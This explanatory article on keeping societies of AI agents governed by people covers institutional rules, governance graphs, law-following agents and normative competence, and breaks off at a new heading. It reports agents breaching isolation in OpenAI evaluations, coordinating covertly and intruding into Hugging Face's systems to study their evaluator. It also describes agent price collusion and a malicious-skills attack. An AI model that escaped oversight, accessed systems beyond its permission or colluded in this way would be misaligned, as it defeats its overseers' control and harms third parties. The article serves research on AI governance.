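# Human-governed agent societies: can populations of AI agents be kept aligned with human institutions over time?

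## What it means for people to govern a society of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps to pursue a goal, with limited human direction. For example, an agent asked to find a cheaper electricity contract might search the offers, fill in the forms and write to the supplier. Companies and researchers now run large numbers of these agents, often for weeks at a time, in places where they interact with other agents. An agent society is a lasting population of agents that deal with one another under shared rules or habits. The term doesn't imply that the agents have minds or feelings, so a warehouse of robots that all keep to the right would count as one.

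Each agent has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and has to answer for it. It is hard to hold the agent itself responsible because its operator can copy it, change its underlying model or restart it under another name. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) therefore argues that accountability (the duty to explain an action and bear its consequences) should rest with identifiable people or organisations, with records of what each agent did and which model it ran on.

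Researchers have only recently begun to ask whether people can govern a society of AI agents and keep governing it as the agents change. Most of their vocabulary comes from economics and political science, where scholars have long studied how people who do not fully trust one another manage to live by common rules.

### Institutions

The usual definition of institutions comes from the economic historian Douglass North, who described them in *Institutions* (North, 1991) as "humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic and social interaction". These constraints can be formal, like constitutions, laws and property rights, or informal, like taboos, customs and codes of conduct. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time*, North (1993) also counted enforcement as part of an institution. He distinguished institutions, which are the rules of the game, from organisations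 such as firms, parties and clubs, which are the players.

North used game theory to explain why societies need institutions. Self-interested players usually find it worthwhile to cooperate when they meet repeatedly, know each other's record and are few. Cooperation is hard to sustain when they meet only once, don't know how the others have behaved, or are very numerous. Village trade meets the conditions for cooperation, so it needs few formal institutions. Merchants trading over long distances lacked those conditions. They first coped by sending relatives along with the cargo, and later came to rely on notaries, consuls, standard weights and merchant courts.

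Agent societies look more like the long-distance trade. They can be very large, their members may vanish or change between deals, and an agent's name is weak evidence of how it has behaved in the past. Because an operator can log everything an agent does, agent societies could have better records than any medieval port, but people would still need to read them for them to be useful.

The word "humanly" in North's definition fits agents badly, because agents that work together develop conventions that no person devised. For agent societies, it is safer to define an institution as a set of rules, formal or informal, that structures how members of a group act towards one another, together with ways of applying those rules. A norm is a shared expectation about what members should do, whether or not anyone has written it down. A sanction is a penalty that falls on an agent or its operator for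 breaking a rule. According to Cole (2017), in *Laws, norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development framework*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, best known for her work on how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries, defined a rule as a norm plus a specified sanction.

### Ostrom's three levels of rules

Ostrom and her colleagues also sorted rules into three levels. Operational rules govern daily conduct. Collective-choice rules settle who may change the operational rules, and how. Constitutional rules settle who holds authority in the first place. McGinnis (2020) sums up governance in *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop* as determining "who can do what to whom, and on whose authority".

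In an online marketplace where agents trade second-hand goods for people, a woman's agent might buy a camera from a dealer's agent, and the camera might arrive broken. Under the market's rules, the seller would owe a refund within ten days, and an agent that missed the deadline would lose its access. Rules about who may bid, what counts as delivery and what happens to agents that cheat are all operational.

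Suppose that complaints like hers pile up, and the market begins to require a photograph taken on the day of sale. Somebody made that change under some procedure, perhaps a decision by a committee of the company that owns the market, or a vote among the operators. That procedure belongs to the collective-choice level. Constitutional questions include why that committee has the power to decide, whether agents may sit on it, who can dismiss its members, whether the woman can take the market to an outside court, and who can shut the market down.

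People could hand much of this over to agents without losing control of the market. Agents could apply the refund rule, freeze the accounts of cheats, and adjust fees or bidding rules hourly, so long as someone can overrule those adjustments. People would have to keep the constitutional level for themselves, because a body that can rewrite its own authority is not accountable to anyone.

Influence also runs upwards, from everyday operational behaviour to constitutional rules, as Cole shows with Prohibition in the United States. The Eighteenth Amendment banned the production, transport and sale of alcohol, and Congress filled in the details with an ordinary statute, the Volstead Act. At first people mostly complied, but then black markets grew, organised crime corrupted the police, and drinking climbed back towards its old level. That behaviour led to the Twenty-first Amendment, which repealed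 the Eighteenth in 1933.

People both violated Prohibition and repealed it, so the repeal can fairly be seen as a democracy correcting itself. In an agent society, the pressure from below would come from agents, and changing the rules in response might mean accepting conduct that no person had chosen. Keeping a rule on paper doesn't offer much protection either. Cole points out that when enforcement is rare enough, it no longer makes sense to call something a rule, and he doubts that anyone can set that threshold objectively.

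### The question stated exactly

A society of agents stays human-governed if people keep control of the constitutional level and can still correct the two levels below it as operators copy, update and replace the agents.

People can govern a society of AI agents without intervening in every decision. Törnberg would let agents pursue their tasks this way, provided that people retain authority over the society's collective purposes and limits. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) add a practical reason, which is that continuous human oversight would hold the whole system to human speed and forfeit the autonomy that operators wanted.

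Human governance requires more than a legal right to overrule. To correct a rule, somebody has to notice that it is going wrong, understand why, and be able to reverse it while that still helps. Governance also requires contestability, which means that those affected by a decision can take a challenge to a person who can change it.

Most of the difficulty is in the third condition. North criticised economists for assuming that neither institutions nor time matter to growth. A marketplace may meet the first two conditions on the day it opens. Its owner could then have agents draft rule changes for a human committee to sign. In the first year, the committee might send back one draft in three. Several model updates later, it might receive hundreds of drafts a week and sign them all. No agent would have broken a rule or seized control, and people would still approve every change, but they could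 not explain what they had signed. The agent population may also have drifted, meaning that its values, norms or conduct have gradually moved away from what people authorised, and the committee would be slow to notice.

### Cooperation, obedience and legitimacy

Discussions of agent societies easily conflate three properties, each of which can exist without the other two: whether the agents cooperate with one another, whether they obey human rules, and whether those rules are legitimate, meaning that whoever makes them has the right to do so as well as the power.

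A price cartel has only cooperation. Suppose that all the agents selling cameras in the marketplace hold their prices at the same high level. They cooperate very well, but they break competition law, nobody had the right to impose the arrangement, and nobody outside the cartel gains from it.

Törnberg recounts that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations were supposed to work in isolation but found an unauthorised channel. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed shared conventions. About 700 of them then joined an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to learn about the system that was evaluating them. The agents cooperated impressively, but in Ostrom's terms they were no longer only acting under the rules; they were also targeting the way people applied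 them.

Suppose the agents in the marketplace only obey its rules. The owner writes rules that list its own goods first and charge rivals a double fee, and every agent complies. An agent that spots a fraudulent buyer doesn't warn the others, because no rule requires it to. Rules that favor the owner fit North's view that those with the bargaining power to create formal rules usually create them to serve their own interests.

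Prohibition is an example of legitimacy without effective control, at least if legitimacy is judged by procedure. Two-thirds of both houses of Congress proposed the amendment and three-quarters of the states ratified it, as the Constitution requires. Large numbers of people disobeyed it anyway, and rival gangs fought over the alcohol trade.

The distinction affects what counts as evidence. Researchers can measure cooperation and obedience in controlled experiments. Törnberg proposes using such experiments to measure a population's collective capability, or what it can accomplish, and its collective alignment, or how far it stays within purposes and limits that people have set. But he concedes that the experiments cannot determine whether those purposes are legitimate, a question that requires political argument.

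Asking members whether they approve of an institution is also not enough, because they can be content with one that harms outsiders, as in a cartel. McGinnis's criteria for judging an institution include efficiency, accountability and legitimacy, but the legitimacy is "as seen by participants in decision processes". A test for agent societies has to include the people who bear the results, and Törnberg accordingly wants human authority over agents to be accountable to the people it affects.

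### From traffic laws to simulated towns

The idea of giving artificial agents laws is older than language models. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995), which credits earlier work by Moses and Tennenholtz, describes a Stanford project that planned to fill a building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. One programmer could not control them all, and would have to start again whenever a robot joined or left. Negotiating at every encounter would overwhelm the robots. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a few laws that every programmer would accept in advance. For example, if all robots keep to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without having to negotiate or appeal to a controller.

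They then worked out how different laws affect the robots' travel on a square grid with *n* rows and *n* columns. Their first law sends every robot along one fixed, snaking loop through all the squares. It needs no sensors and rules out collisions, but a robot may need on the order of *n*² steps to reach its goal. On a grid of 100 by 100, a robot heading for the square just behind it has to travel 9,999 steps. Their second law assumes that robots can detect others one square away. It lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the first, with first come, first served at the junctions, and lets robots plan routes close to the best possible without collisions. The better law left individual programmers more freedom, but it depended on what the robots could perceive. The researchers also proved that finding useful laws automatically is in general NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as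 the problem grows.

All of this assumes that every programmer obeys. Work on electronic institutions dropped that assumption. *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions*, by Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, addresses open systems, where different people build the agents, the membership changes and each agent pursues its own interests. The paper says that such agents can't be expected to follow the rules, so it presents a software platform that enforces them. Agents may interact only in "scenes", each with a protocol that fixes who can say what, to whom and when. In an English auction, for example, each bid must exceed the one before.

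Their worked example was a marketplace, a double auction. Traders register what they want to buy or sell in one scene and trade in another, while an agent belonging to the institution runs the auctions. No outside agent may take that role, which keeps traders from running the auctions they trade in. In Ostrom's terms, this restriction is a small constitutional rule written into software. The question of who may revise the rules hardly came up, because human designers specified and checked them before admitting the agents.

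Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis came closer to Ostrom's work in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*. They studied self-organising institutions that allocate scarce resources, and treated allocation as a problem of managing a common pool, which was Ostrom's own subject. They expected both deliberate and accidental errors, so they cared more about whether the mechanism would endure than about whether the division was optimal.

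Language models changed the kind of agent that scholars had to think about. *Generative Agents* (2023) introduced Smallville, a simulated small town reminiscent of the game The Sims, whose inhabitants ran on a language model and remembered the parts of town they had seen. Project Sid followed in 2024 with large populations in the game Minecraft. Akkil and colleagues report that its agents took up specialised roles and spread cultural norms, including religion. Both societies ran in closed game worlds, Smallville for one to seven simulated days and Project Sid for four hours of real time. They had soft norms but nothing like the enforced protocols of the electronic institutions. Later platforms such as Emergence World run for weeks and let agents vote on binding rules.

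### Agent populations in late 2026

Agent populations now run outside the laboratory. Akkil and colleagues list customer-service fleets, research assistants, agents that manage infrastructure, and ecosystems that mix agents from several vendors, all running continuously. Who governs them depends a good deal on how many operators are involved. A company that runs its own customer-service fleet controls all three levels of rules, and governing the fleet is close to ordinary management, at least until its agents start dealing with another operator's agents.

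When many operators bring their agents to one place, someone has to make rules between them. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is one such place. MoltJournal, a scientific journal for autonomous research agents, is another, and its rules are unusually explicit. Its constitution is machine-readable, a public log records its decisions, and lasting operators are held accountable. Törnberg, who designed and runs the journal, presents it as an illustration of his principles, so it is too early to count it as evidence that they work.

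The OpenAI agents of July 2026 fit neither description. They had a single operator, which had not intended them to form a society, so a definition limited to planned societies would exclude them.

There are four competing views on how to keep populations of AI agents answerable to people. The first relies on well-designed institutions, and the second on agents whose character leads them to follow laws and norms. The third is that human control will fail by default. The fourth prioritizes legal responsibility, whether through legal standing for agents or liability for their operators. Proponents of these views disagree on five questions: whether a group of well-behaved agents behaves well, whether the agents' values and norms drift over time, whether rules and penalties bind agents that an operator can copy or replace, whether people can oversee more agents than they can watch, and who has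 the right to set the rules and to whom those rule-makers are accountable.

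## The case for well-designed institutions

Supporters of well-designed institutions believe that order in an agent society comes more from the rules than from the agents. They point out that the same population behaves differently when its rules change, and that people can read and rewrite rules but mostly can't read or rewrite the inside of a model. They conclude that safety should rest on rules that still work when the agents are imperfect, much as a shop counts its tills every evening whether or not it trusts the cashiers.

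### The same agents under different rules

In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) had language models play all the traders in a small market and changed only the rules of exchange. Four buyers valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers could supply it at a cost of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each trader could make one trade per period. The best possible result was three trades, with gains of 70, 45 and 5, or 120 in total. In a call market, everyone submits a sealed offer and a fixed procedure matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. Agents realised 88.6% of the possible gain under these rules, but only 56.4% when the same agents bargained in random pairs.

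Part of that gap arose because random pairing breaks up some of the best matches, so even perfect bargainers would average only about 84% of the maximum in this market. The rest came from how the agents bargained. The rules also affected who gained. Buyers received 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted take-it-or-leave-it prices, but only 14.3% when buyers posted the prices themselves.

Rules can also change how much harm agents do to one another. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) had groups of three agents contribute resources towards a shared target over several rounds. If a group fell short, the game eliminated one agent. Depending on the rule, this was the poorest, the richest, one chosen at random, or one the agents voted out. A fifth rule eliminated nobody until the end, and then everyone if the group was still short. Chen ran 33,924 games with seven models, changing only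 the sentence that stated the rule. The share of agents eliminated differed between the safest and most dangerous rules by at least 22 percentage points for every model, and by 58 points for one.

But the safest rule differed between models. Eliminating the richest agent worked best for Gemini 3 Pro, which lost 9% of its agents under it, and worst for Claude Haiku 4.5, which lost 58%. Chupilkin's markets show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash realised all the possible gain in the call market but only 35.2% in a continuous auction, where traders arrive one at a time and either accept a standing offer or post their own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in the continuous auction than in the call market.

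The reverse experiment, with the same rules and different models, also produced large differences. Akkil and colleagues started five copies of Emergence World from the same point, four with a single model each and one with a mixture. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports outcomes ranging from stable government by discussion to the loss of all ten agents within four days in the Grok world. Supporters of institutions can fairly reply that nobody enforced the rules in those worlds, where reporting a crime had no effect. Chen's games are a better test because the software applied every rule, and the result still depended on the model.

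So the evidence supports a weaker claim than the opening one. Chupilkin reports that changing the rules has about as much effect as large differences between models. How well a rule works also depends partly on which model it governs.

A change of rules can sometimes succeed where a better model fails, because even a better model can't use reasoning to recover information it never receives. Han (2026) demonstrates this in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, using sixteen clues that together identified one of twelve answers. Under the full procedure, four agents each transcribed four clues, a checker compared every transcript with the original, and a final agent chose an answer from the combined table. With this procedure, a model with 8 billion parameters found the answer every time. A model almost nine times its size, given the same clues without the procedure, scored 58 percentage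 points lower.

Han also found that the advantage disappears when nobody can check the reports that the procedure relies on, or when a stronger model can do the sorting by itself. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), the benefit of self-government depended on the supply of fish. Five agents shared a fishery and could write their own laws, as short programs, and vote on them. When fish were abundant, self-government raised the chance that the whole group survived by 22.5 percentage points, but it gave no such advantage when the fishery could not feed all five.

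### Rules as a public file

The owner of a marketplace cannot inspect the models that outside traders bring, and would have trouble interpreting them if it could. But it can change the refund rule in an afternoon. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) build on this advantage by proposing to write the whole institution as a public data file, which they call a governance graph, and to keep it separate from the code of any agent.

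Suppose the camera marketplace adopts such a graph to deal with its price cartel. Each seller's agent is always in one of a few public states, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and its state determines what it can do. The graph lists every permitted move between states and what triggers it. A monitoring program, the Oracle, looks only at public evidence such as prices, quantities and message logs, and opens a case when it finds a forbidden pattern. An enforcement program, the Controller, then moves the agent to its new state, applies the sanction and records what happened in a log that nobody can rewrite. Warnings and suspensions expire after a time, and a fined agent can regain its standing by earning credits through good conduct.

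In a companion paper that shares the title *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) state one such rule in full. Any firm in the market must choose its quantities independently, and if the Oracle detects evidence of collusion in public market data, the firm moves from active to warned. Under Ostrom's definition, this consequence makes the requirement a rule rather than a norm. Pierucci and colleagues argue that training and written instructions give agents only norms, because nothing happens to an agent that ignores them.

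The penalty has to be large enough to make collusion unprofitable on average. If *p* is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, *S* is the size of that penalty and *G* is the extra profit from colluding, then the institution needs *pS* ≥ *G*. For example, if colluding brings in an extra 100 and the Oracle catches one case in four, the penalty must be at least 400. An agent that seeks profit then has no reason to collude, even if it doesn't respect the rule. In simulated markets, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found much less collusion under a graph than under a written ban.

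Nobody can edit the graph while the agents are running, and a cryptographic fingerprint lets anyone confirm that the rules in force are the published ones. Between runs, a person whom Pierucci and colleagues call the institutional modeller can redesign it. In Ostrom's terms, the graph contains the operational rules, while collective-choice decisions about changing them are made outside it by whoever employs the modeller. This keeps agents from rewriting their own rules, but it also means that the graph can be fully public while the decisions to change it are hidden.

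Pierucci and colleagues concede that the modeller's job is hard. A graph with two states needs only about three settings, but it doesn't distinguish a small pricing anomaly from an organised cartel. A graph with four states can represent the difference, but it needs at least eighteen settings. They also accept that their approach moves the alignment problem from the design of agents to the design of institutions.

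They think the move is worthwhile because it makes large populations easier to verify. An inspector who examined the agents themselves would have to check every agent and every pair, since two agents that behave well alone may behave badly together. A population of *N* agents contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so a thousand agents form 499,500 pairs. The graph stays the same size however many agents join. They say an inspector needs to verify it only once, and after that the work of monitoring grows in proportion to the population.

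Their proof shows only that, with a large enough sanction, no single agent gains by departing from the good outcome. But agents in a cartel depart together, and the same rules may also allow much worse stable outcomes. Chen measured how often this happens by comparing each model with a simulated group that picks the most cooperative stable outcome available. Under the rule that eliminates the poorest agent, all seven models ended in unsafe outcomes more often than the cooperative group did, by 11 to 67 percentage points. An inspector therefore has to watch how a particular population behaves under the graph, and do so again when the population changes, which brings back some of the work the graph was supposed to remove.

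### A journal where agents must review to publish

Pierucci and colleagues focus on penalties. Törnberg asks what else an institution has to do, using scientific publishing by autonomous research agents as his example. Every manuscript takes someone's time to evaluate, but academia rewards writing papers much more than reviewing them. Human scientists have coped because papers take a long time to write and researchers feel some duty to review. Agents have no such duty, and they can produce manuscripts far faster than anyone can review them.

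His remedy is a system he calls evaluate-to-publish. Operators earn credits when their agents write adequate reviews or make editorial decisions, and they spend credits when their agents submit papers. The number of credits a submission requires depends on how much evaluation it needs. Before its agents could submit fifty papers, a laboratory would have to supply a comparable amount of reviewing.

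The system is an application of the first of seven principles. Törnberg attaches a doubt or an open question to each of them.

| Principle | Rule for a journal run by agents | Törnberg's doubt or open question |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contribution | Operators earn the right to submit by reviewing | Operators may collude, write shallow reviews or shut out newcomers |
| Accountable authority | Editors keep their powers only while they perform well, and authors can appeal | Scores may reward conformity and entrench established evaluators; appeals may repeat the same bias |
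| Separate functions | Reviewers judge whether a finding is sound; a separate ranking directs attention to important work | Does separation improve reliability without harming coordination? |
| Independent perspectives | Reviewers come from different operators and model families, and record their verdicts before seeing the others' | When does sharing information help, and when does it spread mistakes? |
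| Criticism and correction | Publication is provisional, and replications and challenges earn rewards | Constant scrutiny may produce noise and strategic challenges |
| Human direction | People set research goals, and agents choose the methods | Rewards may favour measurable progress over real discoveries |
| Learning and adaptation | People compare rules by experiment and revise them | Rules that work separately may fail in combination |

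Two operators could abuse reciprocity by having their agents approve each other's papers to collect credits. Törnberg's answer is to have agents review the reviews. Those second reviews could be just as shallow, so at some point the journal needs a judge who doesn't earn credits for the work, probably a person with limited time.

Independent perspectives may matter more for agents than for people. Human reviewers who agree have usually reached their views through different training and experience, but agents that run on the same model may agree because they share a mistake. Five such reviews then provide little more evidence than one. Törnberg therefore wants journals to record which model produced each contribution.

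Törnberg's journal, MoltJournal, puts five of the principles into practice. He does not list the other two, human direction and institutional learning, which bear most directly on whether people keep control over time. A journal can work without them while its founder is watching it closely.

### Planned and accidental economies

Unlike a journal, a whole economy of agents may have no owner who can set its rules. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. They classify these economies by origin and permeability. People may plan such an economy, or it may emerge by accident as companies deploy agents for their own reasons. Permeability is how much the agent economy and the human economy affect each other. Unless something changes, they expect the result to be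 accidental and highly permeable. In the most permeable case, agents buy and sell in the ordinary human economy.

Their concern about permeability comes partly from finance. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs apparently set off a sudden market collapse. Agents that negotiate with one another at similar speeds could disrupt prices, credit or supplies that people depend on just as suddenly. Sealing the agents off completely would prevent that, but Tomašev and colleagues point out that it would also make them useless, because their value depends on dealing with people and ordinary businesses.

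They look for arrangements in between. For example, agents could pay one another in their own currency, as fast as they liked, but convert it into ordinary money only through exchanges that people supervise. A collapse in the agent currency would then have fewer ways to spread to the human economy. Partial sealing is difficult in practice, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when agents it meant to isolate broke into Hugging Face.

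An agent currency could also help settle conflicts between users. Suppose two people's agents are trying to book the same holiday flat for the same week. If every user starts with an equal amount of the currency, each agent can bid according to how much its user wants the flat. An agent that gives way can receive compensation and spend it on something its user cares about more. Tomašev and colleagues borrow a test of fairness from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, which is that no user should end the auction preferring another user's goods and leftover currency to their own.

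Tomašev and colleagues also see problems with equal shares. A more capable agent may bid more cleverly, so equal money does not guarantee an equal chance, and people without an agent are left out of the auction. Equal shares also invite fraud, since one person could register a thousand agents and claim a thousand shares. To prevent this, they suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person. They would also have agents carry signed credentials, such as a marketplace's record of completed sales, which a buyer's agent could check before making a deal.

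The larger difficulty is that no single company or government controls how permeable the agent economy is, because that depends on what all of them do. Before a planned sandbox economy could organise cooperation among agents, companies and governments would have to agree on its boundaries, even though each could profit from ignoring them.

### Sixteen institutions

*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) offers a checklist for finding anything these proposals might have overlooked. It is based on the work of the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that every lasting society has to secure resources, pursue collective goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Ruan divides each of these four functions into the same four again, which gives sixteen institutions, including investment, legislation, courts and education.

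Ruan applied the scheme to OpenClaw, an ecosystem of agents that users run independently. The agents acquire skills from a public registry, and many meet on Moltbook. Ruan split the sixteen institutions into sixty-four smaller functions and found evidence of at most 19% of them in OpenClaw. Some of the gaps have had visible consequences, such as an attack involving 1,184 malicious skills, the kind of attack that an institution for checking quality is meant to prevent.

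An agent society may not need everything that a human one does. Agents compete for scarce resources and get into disputes, so they will probably need some way to allocate resources and settle disputes. Other items on the list reflect how humans live. Parsons included kinship and socialisation because children have to learn a society's values from scratch, but an operator can copy a trained agent along with its values. Ruan reinterprets this institution as the shaping of an agent before its release, but the comparison with human society is then of little use.

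Ruan describes the requirement for all sixteen institutions as a design recommendation that no one has validated empirically. He writes that it would lose support if an agent society stayed cooperative and aligned with fewer than eight of them. Until someone finds or rules out such a society, the list is more useful for identifying missing institutions than for determining which gaps are dangerous.

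### Whether human lessons carry over

The same doubt applies to the institutional view as a whole. Human institutions work on people who have bodies, usually keep one identity for life, and care what their neighbours think. Courts can imprison a fraudster, and a merchant with a bad reputation loses business for years. Neither penalty has much effect on an agent that its operator can replace.

Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that people follow rules partly out of moral commitment, emotion and concern for their reputation, and that AI systems may have no reliable equivalent. They think this strengthens the case for institutions, because when nobody can count on good motives, only external penalties can make agents follow the rules.

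Human law depends more on good motives than that reply implies. Police forces can be small because most people obey most laws without being watched. When large numbers of people disobeyed Prohibition, the police could not enforce it effectively. Under the condition *pS* ≥ *G*, an institution that relied on penalties alone would have to catch a large share of violations or punish the few it caught very heavily. Heavy penalties are more feasible if they fall on operators, as Törnberg proposes, since operators have money, legal identities and reputations to lose.

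In early work, Hyland-Wood and colleagues found that what criminologists know about deterrence in people applied only partly to AI agents.

Törnberg regards his principles as hypotheses and proposes to test them on matched populations, which are groups of agents with the same models, tasks and resources but different rules. Social scientists can rarely do this with people. Two countries with different constitutions also differ in their history, wealth and inhabitants, so the effect of the constitution is hard to isolate. With agents, a researcher can run the same thousand under one set of rules and then under another, as many times as the budget allows.

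One experiment might compare compulsory with voluntary reviewing. The researcher could plant known errors in the manuscripts and count how many the reviewers catch to measure the population's capability. Törnberg would assess alignment separately, by checking whether the agents keep to their authorised goals and resist coordinating without permission. He would also test rules in combination, because a credit system that works with one way of choosing editors may encourage collusion with another.

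Chupilkin and Chen have already run small experiments of this kind. The safest rule differed between models, so Chen proposes certifying rules only provisionally, for a given setting and population, and continuing to monitor them afterwards.

The tests would also have to last long enough for agents to develop conventions or find ways around a rule. Chupilkin's markets ran for five periods, which leaves little time for either. Chen encountered this problem with GPT-5.1. The group sacrificed the poorest agent in 81% of games when the agents were told that the poorest would bear the loss, and in 22% when the payoffs were the same but they weren't told who would lose. When the agents played repeatedly, however, they worked out the hidden rule from who had disappeared and started targeting the poorest agent again.

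## The case for agents that follow laws and norms by themselves

Policing takes few resources only when most people behave without it. Suppose the inspectors of the camera marketplace can prove 100 cases of fraud a day, and a seller's agent gains 100 by passing off a broken camera as a working one. If 100 agents cheat each day, the inspectors can catch them all, and a penalty of 100 wipes out the profit. If 3,000 agents cheat, each has only a one in thirty chance of getting caught, so the penalty has to be at least 3,000 to satisfy *pS* ≥ *G*. More generally, if inspectors can handle *K* cases and agents commit *V* violations, with *V* greater than *K*, then *p* is at most *K*/*V* and the penalty must be at least *GV*/*K*.

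The penalty therefore has to grow with the number of cheats, and at some point operators can't pay it. Each new cheat also makes cheating safer for the rest, so cheating can spread until the market is in disorder, even if its rules and inspectors stay the same. Agents that follow the rules even when nobody is watching slow this spread and leave inspectors free to pursue the few that don't.

Supporters of built-in compliance accept that agent societies need courts and penalties, but argue that these work only if most agents would comply anyway, so developers have to build agents that are disposed to comply. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) adds that people obey the law partly because they fear punishment and partly because they respect the law itself. An agent without that respect may break the law more readily than a person would. If agents complied reliably,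 the state could spend less on investigating them and would have less reason to search their users' private affairs.

The Emergence World experiment fits this argument, because with nobody enforcing the rules, the outcome depended heavily on the model.

### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues propose agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. Such an agent would turn down illegal orders and avoid illegal shortcuts to lawful goals, such as breaking into a dealer's database to find the lowest price he would accept.

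O'Keefe and colleagues contrast this agent with an "AI henchman", which is merely loyal. A henchman obeys the law when breaking it would do its user more harm than good, and otherwise breaks it. Similarly, a drug smuggler might keep to the speed limit because a traffic stop would be far worse for him than a slower trip. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described this attitude in 1897 as that of the "bad man", who cares about law only as a forecast of what will happen to him. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a different attitude, the "internal point of view", in which people treat a rule as a reason for acting and as a standard for judging conduct. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether an AI system can truly hold that attitude, since their proposal only requires it to act as if it did.

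Much alignment research aims to build agents that do what their users intend. But such an agent is only as law-abiding as its user, and it may be a better accomplice than a person, because prison doesn't deter it and it has no reason to testify against its user in exchange for a lighter sentence. Human employees have no duty to obey their employers' unlawful orders, and O'Keefe and colleagues want the same limit to apply to agents.

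O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about government. A politician who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to go along, and some of them may refuse, but AI henchmen would not. The problem also arises in less extreme cases. In one of their examples, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by secretly stopping his medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. Under American law the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent held the warden's job and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a "person" under the relevant statute, the state may have immunity, and the medical staff acted on a forged note. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure when the law should require law-following agents for private uses, where operators can more easily be liable.

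They use "law" to mean existing human law, beginning with the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. They care much more about murder than about jaywalking, and leave the full list open. Designers of the older electronic institutions had to translate every rule into a protocol, but language models can read statutes and court decisions as written, and have become good at it. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's later model o3 earned several A+ grades.

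An agent that reads the law well still needs a way to decide what to do when the law is unclear. It could rely on its own legal reasoning, but it might reach a very unorthodox conclusion and act on it. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing to have the agent predict how a court would rule, which ties its decision to a human authority. The prediction would need limits so that the agent doesn't conclude that a plan is legal because it could bribe the judge, hide the evidence or obtain a pardon. The method also fails for rules that courts rarely get to interpret, including many that bind governments. In hard cases the agent could consult a lawyer, and for less important laws it might be allowed to take some legal risk.

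Two laws can conflict even when each is clear. *Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) simulates a self-driving car that can stay in its lane, as a solid line requires, or cross the line to let an emergency vehicle pass. The car has different preferences for different legal contexts, so the situation determines which rule it puts first. This works when a designer has foreseen the conflict, but a marketplace will produce many conflicts that no designer has foreseen.

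### Reading the norms of a community

Most of what keeps a group working is not in any statute. No law determines how long a buyer's agent may reserve a camera before paying, or whether it should answer a question from a rival. In *Alignment is social*, the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2025) argues that agents need "normative competence", the ability to work out what a community accepts and to predict how it will judge conduct it hasn't seen before. People have this ability and can learn an unfamiliar town's customs by watching, without being given a list.

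Hadfield criticizes the practice of giving a model fixed values. Developers usually train models on people's ratings of their answers or on a written set of principles. She thinks both methods capture a community's norms at one moment, although norms keep changing and can change quickly, as mask-wearing did during the Covid pandemic. A competent agent would have to keep observing the community after its training ended. General principles also need interpretation. Phrases like "due process" mean little without institutions that decide who may argue, what counts as evidence and how to settle disagreements.

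She illustrates the difference with a well-known problem in AI safety. A robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because nothing in its training concerned vases. A human worker paid per box walks around it. His contract doesn't mention the vase either, but he can imagine his employer docking his pay and his neighbours thinking him a fool. In effect, he fills the gaps in the contract with the rules of his community.

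In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) think language models have already solved part of this problem. A model can distinguish a stray sweet wrapper, which is probably rubbish, from a stray phone, which is not, but it often lacks information about the setting. They see little use in a single standard for all agents, because swearing may suit an assistant that writes comedy but would be wrong for one that teaches in a kindergarten. They also argue that people who disagree deeply can live together without one set of shared values if they have accepted ways of settling conflicts.

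Shared standards also make enforcement possible without a central police force. A dishonest seller shunned by one buyer's agent can find another customer, so the agents must all shun it to put it out of business. To do that, they have to agree on what counts as dishonest. Hadfield calls this shared sorting of conduct into acceptable and unacceptable "classification". Groups often reach it by looking to an authoritative source, such as a council of elders or a supreme court. In her account, the source has authority only because everyone knows that everyone else will consult it before deciding whom to punish.

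A newcomer should therefore watch what the group punishes as well as what its members do. Hadfield's laboratory is testing this with language-model agents. The researchers prompt a newcomer to watch for punishment and test whether it finds the institution that guides the group better than a newcomer without the prompt. They also test whether it can learn "silly rules", which don't directly affect anyone's welfare but help sustain a group's system of norms, according to Hadfield's earlier work. She presented these experiments as work in progress, so normative competence is still more a research programme than a demonstrated ability.

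### A newcomer joins a cartel

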